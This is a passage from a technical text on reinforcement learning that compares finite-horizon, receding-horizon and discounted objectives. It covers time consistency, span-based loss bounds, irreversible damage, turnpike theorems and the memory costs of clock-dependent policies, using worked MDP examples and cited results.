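Receding-horizon control protects the machine, but it can fail in a different way. Suppose an agent can either shirk or deliver. Shirking gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing. Delivering gives 1, then 0 on the next step, then 1 on every step after that. The agent should deliver at once, because its long-run average reward is then 1 per step instead of 0.5.

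| Plan | Total over 2 steps | Total over 3 steps | Total over 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Shirk, then deliver on the last step | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shirk throughout | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to shirk now and deliver next. After shirking, it looks two steps ahead again and makes the same plan, so it never delivers. Looking three steps ahead produces a tie, and an agent that looks four steps ahead delivers at once.

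With a fixed deadline of two steps, the agent would shirk once and then deliver, as planned. The failure comes from moving the deadline at every step. At first, the unpaid step after a late delivery lies outside the two steps the agent considers. When the time to deliver arrives, those two steps include the unpaid one, and postponing the delivery excludes it again.

The agent can lose almost all of the available reward. If shirking earned only 0.01, the agent that looks two steps ahead would still put off delivery forever, and would earn 0.01 a step instead of 1. No value of T is safe in every task. If the period without reward after delivery lasts at least T−1 steps, the agent's T-step total includes only the first reward from delivering now. That total is therefore always higher if the agent plans to shirk first and deliver on the last step.

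### Time consistency

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) analyses this kind of failure in general. Its main example is a version of Hutter's waiting problem, in which a single reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to collect the reward on the next step rather than now, so it waits for ever and earns nothing. The shirking agent shows that the problem can occur even with finitely many states and without a reward that keeps growing.

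Lattimore and Hutter write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent at any later time still wants to follow the plan it made earlier. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k .$$

The weights on all the remaining steps may grow or shrink by a common factor as time passes, but their ratios must stay the same. If the ratio between two weights changed, an agent choosing between rewards at those two times would change its mind for some reward sizes.

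A fixed deadline passes this test. The weights are always 1 before the deadline and 0 after it, so their ratios don't change as time passes. The agent's actions may still depend on the number of steps left. For example, the agent with the machine plans from the start to break it on step ten, and follows that plan.

Receding-horizon control with T = 2 fails the test. At time 1, the agent gives the reward at time 2 a weight of 1 and the reward at time 3 a weight of 0. At time 2, it gives both a weight of 1.

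Discounted reward is time-consistent because each step forward multiplies all the remaining weights by 1/γ, which leaves their ratios unchanged. It is also the only time-consistent rule whose weights depend on delay alone and have a finite sum. If w(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away, then after one step the rewards that had weights w(1), w(2), w(3) have weights w(0), w(1), w(2). Their ratios stay the same only if w(n+1) = c·w(n) for some constant c, so w(n) is proportional to cⁿ. The sum is finite only if c is below 1, so c is the usual discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to Strotz (1955) and extend it to agents whose weights change with age.

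Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar inconsistency in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1+n) for a delay of n days, reproduces this pattern. At first, the larger sum is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and the smaller one 100/31, or 3.23. After 30 days, the larger sum is worth 110/2, or 55, and the smaller one 100.

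Small departures from time consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is at most a sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. For an agent that keeps the discount weights but looks only N steps ahead and replans at every step, this bound gives a normalised loss of at most 2γ^N, or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and N = 459. The procrastinating agents do worse because a reward just beyond their horizon goes from no weight to full weight in a single step.

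An agent that knows it will change its mind can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a series of players, one for each time step, each with its own weights. In one example, the first player can take a sure outcome it values at 8, or let the second player choose between outcomes the first values at 9 and 5. The second player has different weights and would choose the outcome the first values at 5, so the first player should take the 8. Lattimore and Hutter prove that in their setting there is always a stable set of choices, in which no player gains by changing its own action alone. There may be more than one such set. The waiting example with a two-step view has two, one in which the agent collects 1/2 immediately and one in which it collects 2/3 a step later.

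Serious procrastination may be uncommon in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess routinely search to a fixed depth, and that bad cases seem rare, presumably because most games do not have the kind of rewards that cause procrastination. Receding-horizon control also remains a standard method in robotics, and Lee gives it two chapters.

### How discounting neglects the future

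A discounted agent never abandons its plan merely because time has passed, but the plan can be short-sighted. Suppose the unpaid period after delivery lasts eight steps instead of one. At γ = 0.9, delivering at once has a normalised value of 0.1 + 0.9⁹, or 0.487, and shirking for ever has a value of 0.5, so the discounted agent shirks. An agent that looks ten steps ahead and replans at every step also shirks for ever, but it always intends to deliver nine steps later.

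Discounting can also make a permanent loss look negligible if the loss starts far enough in the future. Losing 0.8 a step for ever, starting n steps from now, reduces the discounted sum by

$$\sum_{t=n}^{\infty}0.8\,\gamma^t=\frac{0.8\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 this is 80 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 when n reaches 437. An agent with this discount factor would therefore give up 0.8 a step forever, starting 437 steps from now, to get one extra reward of 1 now. At γ = 0.999 it would make the same trade if the loss started at least 6,682 steps away.

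The T-step agent with the machine does its damage on its last step. The discounted agent has no last step, but at any time it would accept extra reward in exchange for a permanent loss that starts far enough in the future, because discounting makes the loss count for less than the reward. A higher γ lengthens the delay this requires, but the delay is finite for any fixed γ below 1.

### Preferences that a fixed discount cannot represent

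The examples so far take the designer's rewards as given and show that a discount factor can be too low. Some preferences do not fit any fixed discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes on which the agent jumps down at some point.

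A standard model of this walk has one state for each path, a reward for each move and a fixed γ. At γ = 0.9, the utilities of the high path and the four mixed routes determine the rewards. These rewards give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and so is their order, since the low path should be better than the middle one. Pitis reports that the contradiction arises for every γ in [0, 1).

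A fixed γ gives every one-step delay the same proportional effect. If the agent spends one more step on its current path before choosing between two futures, the difference in value between those futures shrinks by the factor γ, whichever path it is on. This is a limitation because someone might care less about a delay on a pleasant path than about a delay on an unpleasant one.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* sets out seven axioms for rational preferences over futures. The first four are standard conditions from expected utility theory, and the others concern planning over time. One of these, for example, requires the agent's preferences between plans before it takes an action to match its preferences just afterwards. The axioms lead to a value of the form

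$$U(s,a)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s')\big],$$

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given plan, R is a reward, and U(s′) is the utility of following that plan from the next state. The factor Γ takes the place of γ. It can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 in places, as long as the far future is discounted overall. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* states that the cliff utilities satisfy all seven axioms, so the contradiction does not show that these preferences are irrational.

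The example has limited practical force. Pitis chose the utilities to make the point and did not measure anyone's preferences. He also proves that, under his axioms, a model with a fixed γ can match the utility of the best policy exactly. The mismatch affects the values of suboptimal policies, so it matters most when an agent cannot find or carry out the best policy, or when a designer tries to infer rewards from a person's comparisons between imperfect plans. T-step reward is no more flexible in this respect, because it gives rewards a weight of 1 up to the deadline and 0 after it.

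### When neglect is harmless

Ignoring what comes after the deadline does little harm if the agent can recover cheaply from any state in which it ends. The span measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. It is the largest difference between any two states in b*, the bias of the best average-reward policy:

$$\operatorname{sp}(b^*)=\max_s b^*(s)-\min_s b^*(s).$$

For the office robot, the span is about 0.53, so holding a cup of coffee at the start adds about half a reward over the whole future.

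The span leads to a bound on the loss from working in repeated T-step blocks. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, give the equation from which it follows. They consider environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The best average reward ρ* is then the same from every starting state, and

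$$\rho^*+b^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b^*(s')\Big].$$

If the agent always takes an action that attains the maximum, its expected reward on each step is ρ* plus the expected drop in bias. Over T steps, the biases in between cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big]=T\rho^*+b^*(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\big[b^*(s_T)\big]\;\ge\;T\rho^*-\operatorname{sp}(b^*).$$

The best T-step policy maximises the sum on the left, so it earns at least this much from the same starting state. The bound holds for every starting state, so it applies to each new block wherever the previous one ended. Dividing by T shows that an agent repeating T-step blocks falls short of the best average reward by at most sp(b*)/T per step.

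A similar bound for discounting follows from the weighted average that links the two normalised values. The best average-reward policy falls short by at most sp(b*)/T at horizon T, so under discounting it falls short by at most

$$\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\,T\gamma^{T-1}\,\frac{\operatorname{sp}(b^*)}{T}=(1-\gamma)\operatorname{sp}(b^*).$$

The best discounted policy has a normalised value at least as high in every state. The policy's average reward is the average of that value over the states it visits in the long run, so its average reward is also within (1−γ)·sp(b*) of the best. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) states the closely related result that the best normalised discounted value is within this amount of ρ* in every state, and credits it to Wei and colleagues (2020).

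The two bounds are equal when T = 1/(1−γ). A longer horizon of either kind tightens the bound, and a bound below 0.01 requires a horizon more than 100 times the span. Zurek and Chen note that the span is never larger than the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. If the agent can get from any state to any other within about 20 steps on average, it therefore loses at most about 0.01 per step by using blocks of 2,000 steps.

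A repairable machine illustrates both bounds. Suppose a broken machine works again after five steps without reward. The best average reward is still 0.8, and the span is 4, because a breakdown forfeits five steps of reward at 0.8 each. With T = 10, the agent still breaks the machine at the end of each block. Each later block then has five steps with no reward, four at 0.8 and one at 1, for a total of 4.2. The agent averages 0.42 a step, which is 0.38 less than the best average and just within the bound of 0.4. With T = 100, the loss is 0.038 and the bound is 0.04. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bound is also 0.04, but the discounted agent never breaks the machine, so it loses nothing.

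The actual loss is sometimes also far below the T-step bound. An office robot working in repeated four-step blocks earns 0.466 per step, about 0.008 below the best average, while the bound allows a loss of 0.13.

The bound for repeated blocks does not cover receding-horizon control, since an agent that keeps replanning may never finish a T-step plan. When shirking gives a reward of 0.01 and the period without reward lasts one step, the span is 1, so an agent that plans in two-step blocks can lose at most 0.5 per step. This agent loses nothing in the long run, because it delivers on the second step of the first block. An agent that also looks two steps ahead but replans at every step loses 0.99 per step.

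Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use T-step blocks to build a learning algorithm that aims for high average reward. Once the algorithm has learned enough of the environment, it repeatedly computes a good T-step policy and follows it for T steps. They compare the algorithm with policies whose average reward over T or more steps is within ε of their long-run average from every starting state. The equation above shows that the best average-reward policy meets this condition once T is at least sp(b*)/ε.

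Researchers also use discounting to maximise average reward. They choose γ close enough to 1 to make the span bound small, then solve the discounted problem. Zurek and Chen do this, as does *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026).

### Irreversible damage

Both guarantees fail when the agent can do permanent damage. With the original machine, which nobody can repair, the best average reward is 0.8 from the working state and 0 from the broken state. The bias is zero in both states, because it measures extra reward relative to the long-run average from that same state. The span is also zero, so the formula sp(b*)/T gives a maximum loss of zero. But the agent that works in repeated blocks loses 0.8 a step from the second block onwards, however large T is.

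The derivation fails between blocks because it assumes that the agent can still reach the same long-run average reward from wherever the previous block ended, which is false once the machine has broken. The bound for discounting makes the same assumption when it averages over the states that the discounted policy visits in the long run. The best average reward may be unreachable from all of those states.

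Zurek and Chen give an example in which discounting fails in this way. From the starting state, a safe action leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A risky action gives a reward of 1 per step, but each time it has a small chance of sending the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, an agent that keeps taking the risky action reaches that state after 1,000 steps on average. The span is again zero, so a loss bound of (1−γ)·sp(b*) would be zero at any γ.

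The discounted value of always taking the risky action is 1/(1−0.999γ), and that of always taking the safe action is 0.5/(1−γ). The safe action is better only when γ is above about 0.999, or equivalently when 1/(1−γ) is above 1,001. At γ = 0.99, the normalised values are 0.91 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one. The agent therefore takes the risk on every step until it ends up with nothing. A 100-step agent makes the same choice, because its expected total reward is 95.2 from the risky action and 50 from the safe one.

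To restore the guarantee for discounting, Zurek and Chen add a second quantity, B. Under any stationary policy, there may be states that the agent sooner or later leaves and never visits again. B is a limit on the expected time it spends in such states. In the example, B is 1,000. They prove that if

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{B+\operatorname{sp}(b^*)},$$

the best discounted policy loses at most 3ε a step compared with the best average reward. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.03 in the example, 1/(1−γ) would have to be 100,000. This is far more than the 1,001 that the example needs, because the theorem has to cover every environment with the same B and span.

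A high enough γ therefore prevents this kind of damage in any finite MDP, which also follows from the existence of Blackwell optimal policies. If an agent works in repeated blocks without a terminal value, there may be no T that prevents it, as in the machine example. But the designer may not know how high γ needs to be. An agent would have to try the risky action about 1,000 times to expect to see the permanent loss once, and outside a simulator that loss can't be undone.

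Kearns and Singh offer two weaker guarantees for an agent that learns in such an environment. The first requires only that the agent end up with a near-optimal policy for whatever state it is then in. The second compares the agent with a policy's long-run average reward from its worst starting state. An agent can break the machine and still meet either guarantee. Every policy earns 0 once the machine is broken, so every policy is optimal from there, and the broken state is also the worst starting state, so the average to match is 0. Hutter makes the more general point that an agent in the real world cannot recover from everything, and gives the loss of an arm as an example.

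## The memory cost of a policy that depends on the time left

An agent with a time-dependent policy needs a clock that counts the steps left, and a decision for every combination of state and steps left. Counting down from T takes about log₂T bits, which is 10 bits for T = 1,000 and 20 bits for T = 1,000,000. The decisions take more memory. A time-dependent policy is in effect a separate stationary policy for each step, so its table is T times as large as the table for a single stationary policy.

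Suppose an environment has 10,000 states and 4 actions. Each action can be encoded in two bits, so a stationary policy takes 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. A time-dependent policy with T = 1,000 takes 2.5 megabytes. Including the time left enlarges the table about as much as adding ten yes-or-no features to the state, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

A laptop can easily hold 2.5 megabytes, but a small controller may not be able to, and the factor of T is a problem on any machine when the state space is large. With a billion states and four actions, a stationary policy takes 250 megabytes and a thousand-step policy takes 250 gigabytes.

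The model of the environment can also grow by a factor of T. Boutilier and colleagues point out that if the transition probabilities change from step to step, describing T steps takes T matrices instead of one. A discounted agent in such an environment has to store them too.

Planning takes a similar amount of computation under the two objectives if T is close to the cut-off time. But in the two versions that Kakade sets out, the T-step planner returns the decisions from every round, while the discounted planner returns only those from its final value table.

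### Storing less

Each round of backward induction uses only the values from the round before, so a planner can keep two value tables in fast memory and write each round's decisions to disk. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) suggests this method for a robot soccer problem. The method reduces the memory needed for planning but not the size of the finished policy.

To save memory, the agent can store only some of the value tables and recompute the decisions between them. With T = 1,000, the planner runs backward induction once and keeps every 32nd value table, or about √T tables. When the agent enters a new block of 32 steps, it reruns backward induction from the stored table for the end of that block and keeps the resulting decisions until the block ends. Each round of backward induction runs at most twice, so the total computation roughly doubles.

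Whether this saves memory depends on the size of the table entries. A value usually takes 64 bits and a choice among four actions takes 2. In the example with 10,000 states, one value table takes 80 kilobytes, so 31 of them take about 2.5 megabytes, as much as the full policy. Wider spacing uses less memory. If the planner keeps only every 200th value table, it needs 320 kilobytes for the four stored tables, 500 kilobytes for the decisions in the current block and 160 kilobytes for two working tables, just under 1 megabyte in total. At T = 100,000, keeping every 2,000th table brings the total to about 9 megabytes, compared with 250 megabytes for the full policy.

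Another method stores only the times at which the decision changes. For the machine that the agent overruns on its last step, the policy needs two rules: maintain while two or more steps are left, and overrun when one is left. In the larger example, each change takes about 12 bits, 10 for the time and 2 for the new action. If the decision in each state changes once on average, the whole policy takes 17.5 kilobytes. The list is smaller than the full table if states average no more than about 166 changes in 1,000 steps.

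A designer can also let the policy change only at a few chosen times. McMillen's team did this for the 2005 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, with handwritten rules such as playing very aggressively when losing with one minute left. Winning mattered more than the number of goals, so McMillen replaced the expected total reward with the probability of reaching a given total, which he calls a thresholded reward. The best policy then depends on both the steps left and the score.

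In a small model of a match, a balanced strategy scores with probability 0.05 per step and concedes with the same probability. An offensive strategy scores with probability 0.25 and concedes with probability 0.5, while a defensive one scores with probability 0.01 and concedes with probability 0.02. The balanced strategy has the best expected goal difference, so an agent that maximises ordinary T-step reward always plays it. But if the team is one goal behind with one step left, the offensive strategy raises the probability of a draw from 0.05 to 0.25. If it is one goal ahead, the defensive strategy raises the probability of keeping the lead from 0.95 to 0.98.

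Tracking the score increases the memory needed. The model has only three states, but with 100 steps the planner has to consider up to 30,603 combinations of state, score and steps left. McMillen shows that if the planner visits each combination once, in order of the steps left, the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. With naive value iteration, it grows with the fifth power.

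### Turnpike theorems

Far from the deadline, the exact number of steps left often doesn't affect the best action. In 1968, Shapiro proved a result of this kind for finite MDPs with a discounted sum that stops after T steps and a fixed γ below 1. Once enough steps are left, every best first decision is also a best decision for the infinite horizon. Such results are called turnpike theorems, by analogy with a driver who takes the motorway on any long enough journey, whatever the destination.

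The reason is that the missing rewards eventually become too small to change the ranking of the actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out everything after k steps lowers the value of each action by between 0 and γ^k/(1−γ). Let δ be the smallest amount, in any state, by which an optimal action beats one that is not optimal. The agent can pick a wrong action only if the missing rewards are worth at least δ, so its decision is right whenever

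$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}<\delta .$$

For the office robot at γ = 0.9, going for coffee is worth 0.1475 more than tidying in unnormalised value. The formula guarantees the right decision with 41 or more steps left, but two steps are enough. The formula's number is so much higher because it allows for the whole error falling on one action. Usually the missing rewards lower the value of every state by a similar amount, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* makes the general point that the speed at which the best finite-horizon policies converge depends on the differences in value between states, and not on the discount factor alone.

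The required number of steps can also be very large. According to *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it is finite for each fixed discount factor but grows without limit near certain values of γ, except in some exceptional MDPs. The three-action example of Kaelbling and colleagues has such a value at γ = 10/11, where the action that pays 10 per step from step 5 ties with the one that pays 11 per step from step 6. Just above 10/11, the action that pays 11 is only slightly better over an infinite horizon. If the discounted sum stops after T steps, the agent chooses this action when T is at least 21 for γ = 0.95, at least 54 for γ = 0.91, and at least 102 for γ = 0.9091.

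When each state has a single best action over the infinite horizon, the turnpike theorem implies that the agent needs to store only one stationary policy for the early steps and separate decisions for the last few, however large T is. The theorem also supports receding-horizon control. *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (2025) notes that an agent can find an optimal infinite-horizon policy by planning a large enough finite number of steps ahead.

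### When the undiscounted version fails

T-step reward has no discount factor to shrink late rewards, so its turnpike theorems need other conditions. Suppose an agent can idle, for a reward of 0.1 per step, or start a job. Starting takes one step without reward, and then the job gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, repeating forever. The job's reward averages 0.5 per step, so the agent should start it.

| Steps left | Start now | Idle once, then start | Better first action |
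|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | start |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | idle |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | start |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | idle |

Whenever the number of steps left is odd, idling for one step before starting avoids a reward of 0 on the last step. With a fixed deadline, the agent idles at most once and loses nothing by it. Under receding-horizon control with an odd T, it idles at every step and earns 0.1 per step instead of 0.5, however large T is.

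Discounting removes the problem. If the agent maximises a discounted sum over T steps with γ = 0.9, it starts at once when T = 2, idles first when T = 3, and starts at once for every T from 4 onwards. Slightly lengthening a short horizon can therefore change the agent's decision from right to wrong.

Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, found exactly when decisions stop varying periodically with the time left. They study the difference between the best T-step reward and T times the best average reward. If this difference converges as T grows, an agent that uses the optimal decisions for a large T at every step gets the best average reward. If it doesn't converge, the agent may get less.

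Schweitzer and Federgruen prove that the difference converges for every terminal value if and only if some average-optimal policy keeps returning, without a fixed period, to every state that any average-optimal policy keeps returning to. This policy may choose actions at random. In one of their examples, one average-optimal policy repeats every four steps and another every three, and mixing the two removes the fixed period. The agent with the job cannot do this, because its only average-optimal behaviour alternates between a paid step and an unpaid one. If the job sometimes took an extra step at random, the advantage of idling first would fade as T grew, and the agent would start at once for all large T.

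When the periodic behavior remains, Schweitzer and Federgruen show that the difference eventually repeats with a fixed period. The period is two for the agent with the job, so it can store one rule for odd numbers of steps left and another for even numbers. A policy can therefore have a short description even if it never settles on a single rule. *Turnpikes in Finite Markov Decision Processes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2023) also proves a turnpike theorem for the undiscounted model and applies it to a random walk.

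### Planning for very long deadlines

Backward induction takes one round per time step, so it is quick for T = 1,000 and slow for T = 10¹². Whether a planner can skip most of the rounds depends on how exact the answer has to be.

*Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* (Tseng, 1990) applies the turnpike idea to discounted problems. Its algorithm runs backward induction from the deadline until it reaches an optimal stationary policy for the infinite horizon, then uses this policy for all earlier steps. To compute the value of following the policy for that long, it repeatedly squares the policy's transition matrix. The first squaring gives the transitions over two steps and the second gives them over four, so a million steps take about 20 squarings.

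The answer is exact if the infinite-horizon problem has a unique optimal stationary policy. Otherwise, Tseng gives a version that comes within any chosen ε of the best value. The running time of both versions grows with log T and 1/(1−γ), so the method works best when T is large and γ is not close to 1. Squaring a matrix also takes a lot of computation when there are many states. With 10,000 states and ten possible next states for each action, repeated squaring takes less computation than applying the policy one step at a time only when T exceeds about 300 million, ignoring constant factors.

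Tseng extends the results to undiscounted problems in which every stationary policy is sure to reach a final state where costs stop. He concedes that the running times are then very long, even for moderately large problems.

The uniqueness condition is needed because, when policies tie, the best decision can keep changing however many steps are left. Tseng gives an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In each state, the agent can either cross to the other state or toss a coin to decide where to go next. Steps cost nothing, but the two states have different costs at the deadline. Every policy is optimal with an infinite horizon, since there is no deadline. If the horizon is finite, the best actions in the two states swap at every step. The choice matters little when many steps are left, because the difference in value between the two states shrinks by a factor of four with each extra step.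 If the final costs differ by 1, the difference is about one millionth with ten steps left.

Other examples are much harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) studies the problem of deciding whether a given action is a best first action when T steps are left. The input gives T in binary, so a deadline of a million steps takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps. The paper proves that the problem is complete for exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve it in polynomial time for every MDP. The result settles a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in 1987.

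The proof relies on the fact that a step of backward induction replaces each value with the largest of several weighted sums. Balaji and colleagues show that a short list of instructions that only add numbers and take maxima can imitate one step of a simple computer program, so repeating the list T times imitates T steps. They then build an MDP whose values track the numbers these instructions compute, so finding the best first action amounts to predicting what the program will do after exponentially many steps.

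This also limits how far a planner can compress a time-dependent policy. If every MDP had a best policy with a short description that was easy to evaluate, a planner could try all such descriptions one after another, using little memory. Balaji and colleagues conclude that some MDPs have no such policy, unless every problem solvable in exponential time can also be solved with polynomial memory, which most theorists doubt. Listing the policy's changes works for the overrun machine, but some policies change too many times for the list to be short.

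The hardness proof works for any discount factor above 0 and up to 1. This is consistent with Tseng's result, because his exact algorithm requires a unique optimal policy, and for a γ such as 0.5 the hard cases must have more than one over the infinite horizon. His approximate version still finds a nearly optimal value quickly, so at such a γ the hard part is choosing between actions of almost equal value. The hardness result does not apply to deadlines of ordinary size, where T is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, because backward induction then takes polynomial time.

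### What a policy loses without a clock

The simplest way to save memory is to use a stationary policy, which ignores the time left, but this sometimes greatly reduces the total reward. Suppose an agent has T steps and can either work or stop at each one. Working gives a reward of 1/T. Stopping gives a reward of 1 but rules out any later reward. The best policy is to work until the last step and stop there, for a total reward of 2 − 1/T, or 1.999 for T = 1,000.

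Without a clock, an agent that always takes the same action earns 1, whether it works throughout or cashes in at once. It can do better by choosing at random. If it cashes in with probability p at each step, its expected total is

$$\Big(1-(1-p)^T\Big)\Big(1+\frac{1-p}{pT}\Big).$$

For large T, the best p is about 1.79/T, and the total is about 1.30. With T = 1,000, the agent cashes in with a probability of about 0.0018 per step. It reaches the deadline without cashing in about 17% of the time, and otherwise it usually gives up some income by cashing in too early. Randomising improves the total here, which is another difference from ordinary discounted problems, where some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

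A coarse clock recovers much of the loss.

| What the agent can tell | Rule | Total for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact steps left | work, then cash in on the last step | 1.999 |
| Which tenth of the time it is in | cash in at the start of the last tenth | 1.900 |
| Which quarter it is in | cash in at the start of the last quarter | 1.750 |
| Which half it is in | cash in at the start of the second half | 1.500 |
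| Nothing | cash in at random | 1.298 |
| Nothing | always take the same action | 1.000 |

An agent needs one bit of memory to track which half of the T steps it is in, and two bits to track which quarter. If the T steps are divided into c equal periods, an agent that cashes in at the start of the last period gets about 1/c less than one with an exact clock. An agent that knows only which half it is in can raise its total from 1.5 to about 1.61 by cashing in at random during the second half.

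In many environments, however, dropping the clock costs almost nothing. If the best average reward ρ* is the same from every state, the span limits this loss, as it does the loss from working in repeated T-step blocks. A stationary policy π* that always attains the maximum in the equation for ρ* and the bias b* earns Tρ* + b*(s₀) minus the expected bias of the state in which it ends. Other actions can only fall short of that maximum, so no policy, with or without a clock, earns more than the same expression with its own final state. The best T-step policy can therefore beat π* only by ending in a different state:

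$$V_T^*(s_0)-V_T^{\pi^*}(s_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[b^*(s_T)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}\big[b^*(s_T)\big]\;\le\;\operatorname{sp}(b^*),$$

where V_T* is the best T-step reward and π_T is a policy that achieves it. The loss over the whole task is at most the span, however large T is.

Without a clock, the office robot loses only the 0.3 it would earn by tidying when it is in the lab on the last step. Over four steps starting in the lab, it earns 1.809 instead of 1.863. As T grows, the loss settles at about 0.16, compared with a span of 0.53. Over 1,000 steps, the robot earns about 474 with or without a clock.

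The agent that can cash in loses half its total, but this does not contradict the bound, because the derivation assumes that the best average reward is the same from every state. Here it is 1/T before the agent cashes in and 0 afterwards, since cashing in ends all income. Changing the example so that the bound applies makes little difference. Suppose the agent's income returns T steps after it cashes in. Working forever then has the best average reward, 1/T, and the span is 1, because an agent that has just cashed in misses T payments of 1/T. The bound on the loss is therefore 1, and the actual loss is 1 − 1/T.

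The loss looks large only because the reward for working in this example shrinks as T grows, which keeps the best possible total at about 2. At T = 1,000, the agent without a clock loses about 0.001 per step. In a fixed environment with a positive average reward, the total grows with T while the span stays the same, so the clock matters less as T grows. A designer deciding whether to drop the clock can therefore compare the span with Tρ*, the total the agent can expect to earn.

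In a fixed finite MDP, the loss from using a stationary average-optimal policy stays below some constant however large T is, even when some damage is permanent. Schweitzer and Federgruen cite Brown's theorem that the best T-step reward stays within a constant of T times the best average reward from the same starting state. The policy's T-step reward also stays within a constant of that value. If nobody can repair the machine, an agent that always maintains it loses only 0.2 in total.

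### Stationary policies with a fictitious discount factor

In practice, designers often use a policy that ignores the time left and train it with a discount factor, even when the task has a fixed deadline and they care equally about every reward before it. They usually do this because discounting makes estimates less noisy and a stationary policy takes less computation to update. Guo, Hu and Zhang, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, call such a discount factor fictitious because it is a tool for training and not part of the objective. They name DQN and DDPG, two widely used deep reinforcement learning methods, among the algorithms that use one.

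Guo and colleagues assume that, under every deterministic stationary policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed rhythm. The probability of being in each state then approaches a long-run value, with an error of at most Cαʰ after h steps, where C is a constant and α is below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove for any stationary policy π that

$$\big|\bar V_\gamma^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{2C(1-\gamma)}{1-\alpha},\qquad
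\big|\bar V_T^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{2C}{T(1-\alpha)}.$$

Both normalised values are therefore close to the average reward when the horizon is long compared with the time it takes for the effect of the agent's starting state to fade. Guo and colleagues also prove that the best normalised T-step value, which may only be achievable by a policy with a clock, is within 2D/T of the best average reward, where D is another constant that depends on the environment.

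Together, these results limit the loss from training with the wrong objective. The best discounted policy falls short of the best T-step policy by at most

$$\frac{2D}{T}+\frac{2C}{T(1-\alpha)}+\frac{4C(1-\gamma)}{1-\alpha}$$

per step. If the designer sets γ = 1 − 1/T, every term shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the loss over the whole episode stays below a constant. If γ stays fixed while T grows, the last term does not shrink. For example, with C = 2 and α = 0.9, it is 0.8 at γ = 0.99, which is almost no guarantee for a value between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, it is 0.08.

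The assumption behind these bounds is strong. It fails for the agent that can cash in, because that agent can never return to work, and even for the office robot, because a robot that always tidies never visits the office. Guo and colleagues note that the assumption holds when every action has some chance of leading to every state, which is rare in a physical task.

Guo and colleagues analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to make successful actions more likely. One widely used version runs an episode of T steps and credits each action with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it in that episode. Actions near the deadline get little credit because few rewards remain. A stationary policy follows the same rule at every step, so the low credit also affects what it does in the same states early in the episode.

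To limit this effect, the version they analyse learns only from the first fraction β of each episode's steps, although it still counts later rewards. Their bound on the resulting error in the gradient, measured against the gradient for average reward, has three parts. The first shrinks as βT grows, the second is proportional to 1 − γ, and the third is proportional to γ^((1−β)T). Raising γ reduces the second part but increases the third. With T = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the factor γ^((1−β)T) is 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and 0.61 at γ = 0.999.

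Guo and colleagues also propose a version without such a cut, which multiplies the contribution of the action at step h by a further γʰ, so actions near the deadline have less influence on the policy. They prove that this factor reduces the original method's bias and improves its convergence in the long run.

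## How much experience each objective demands

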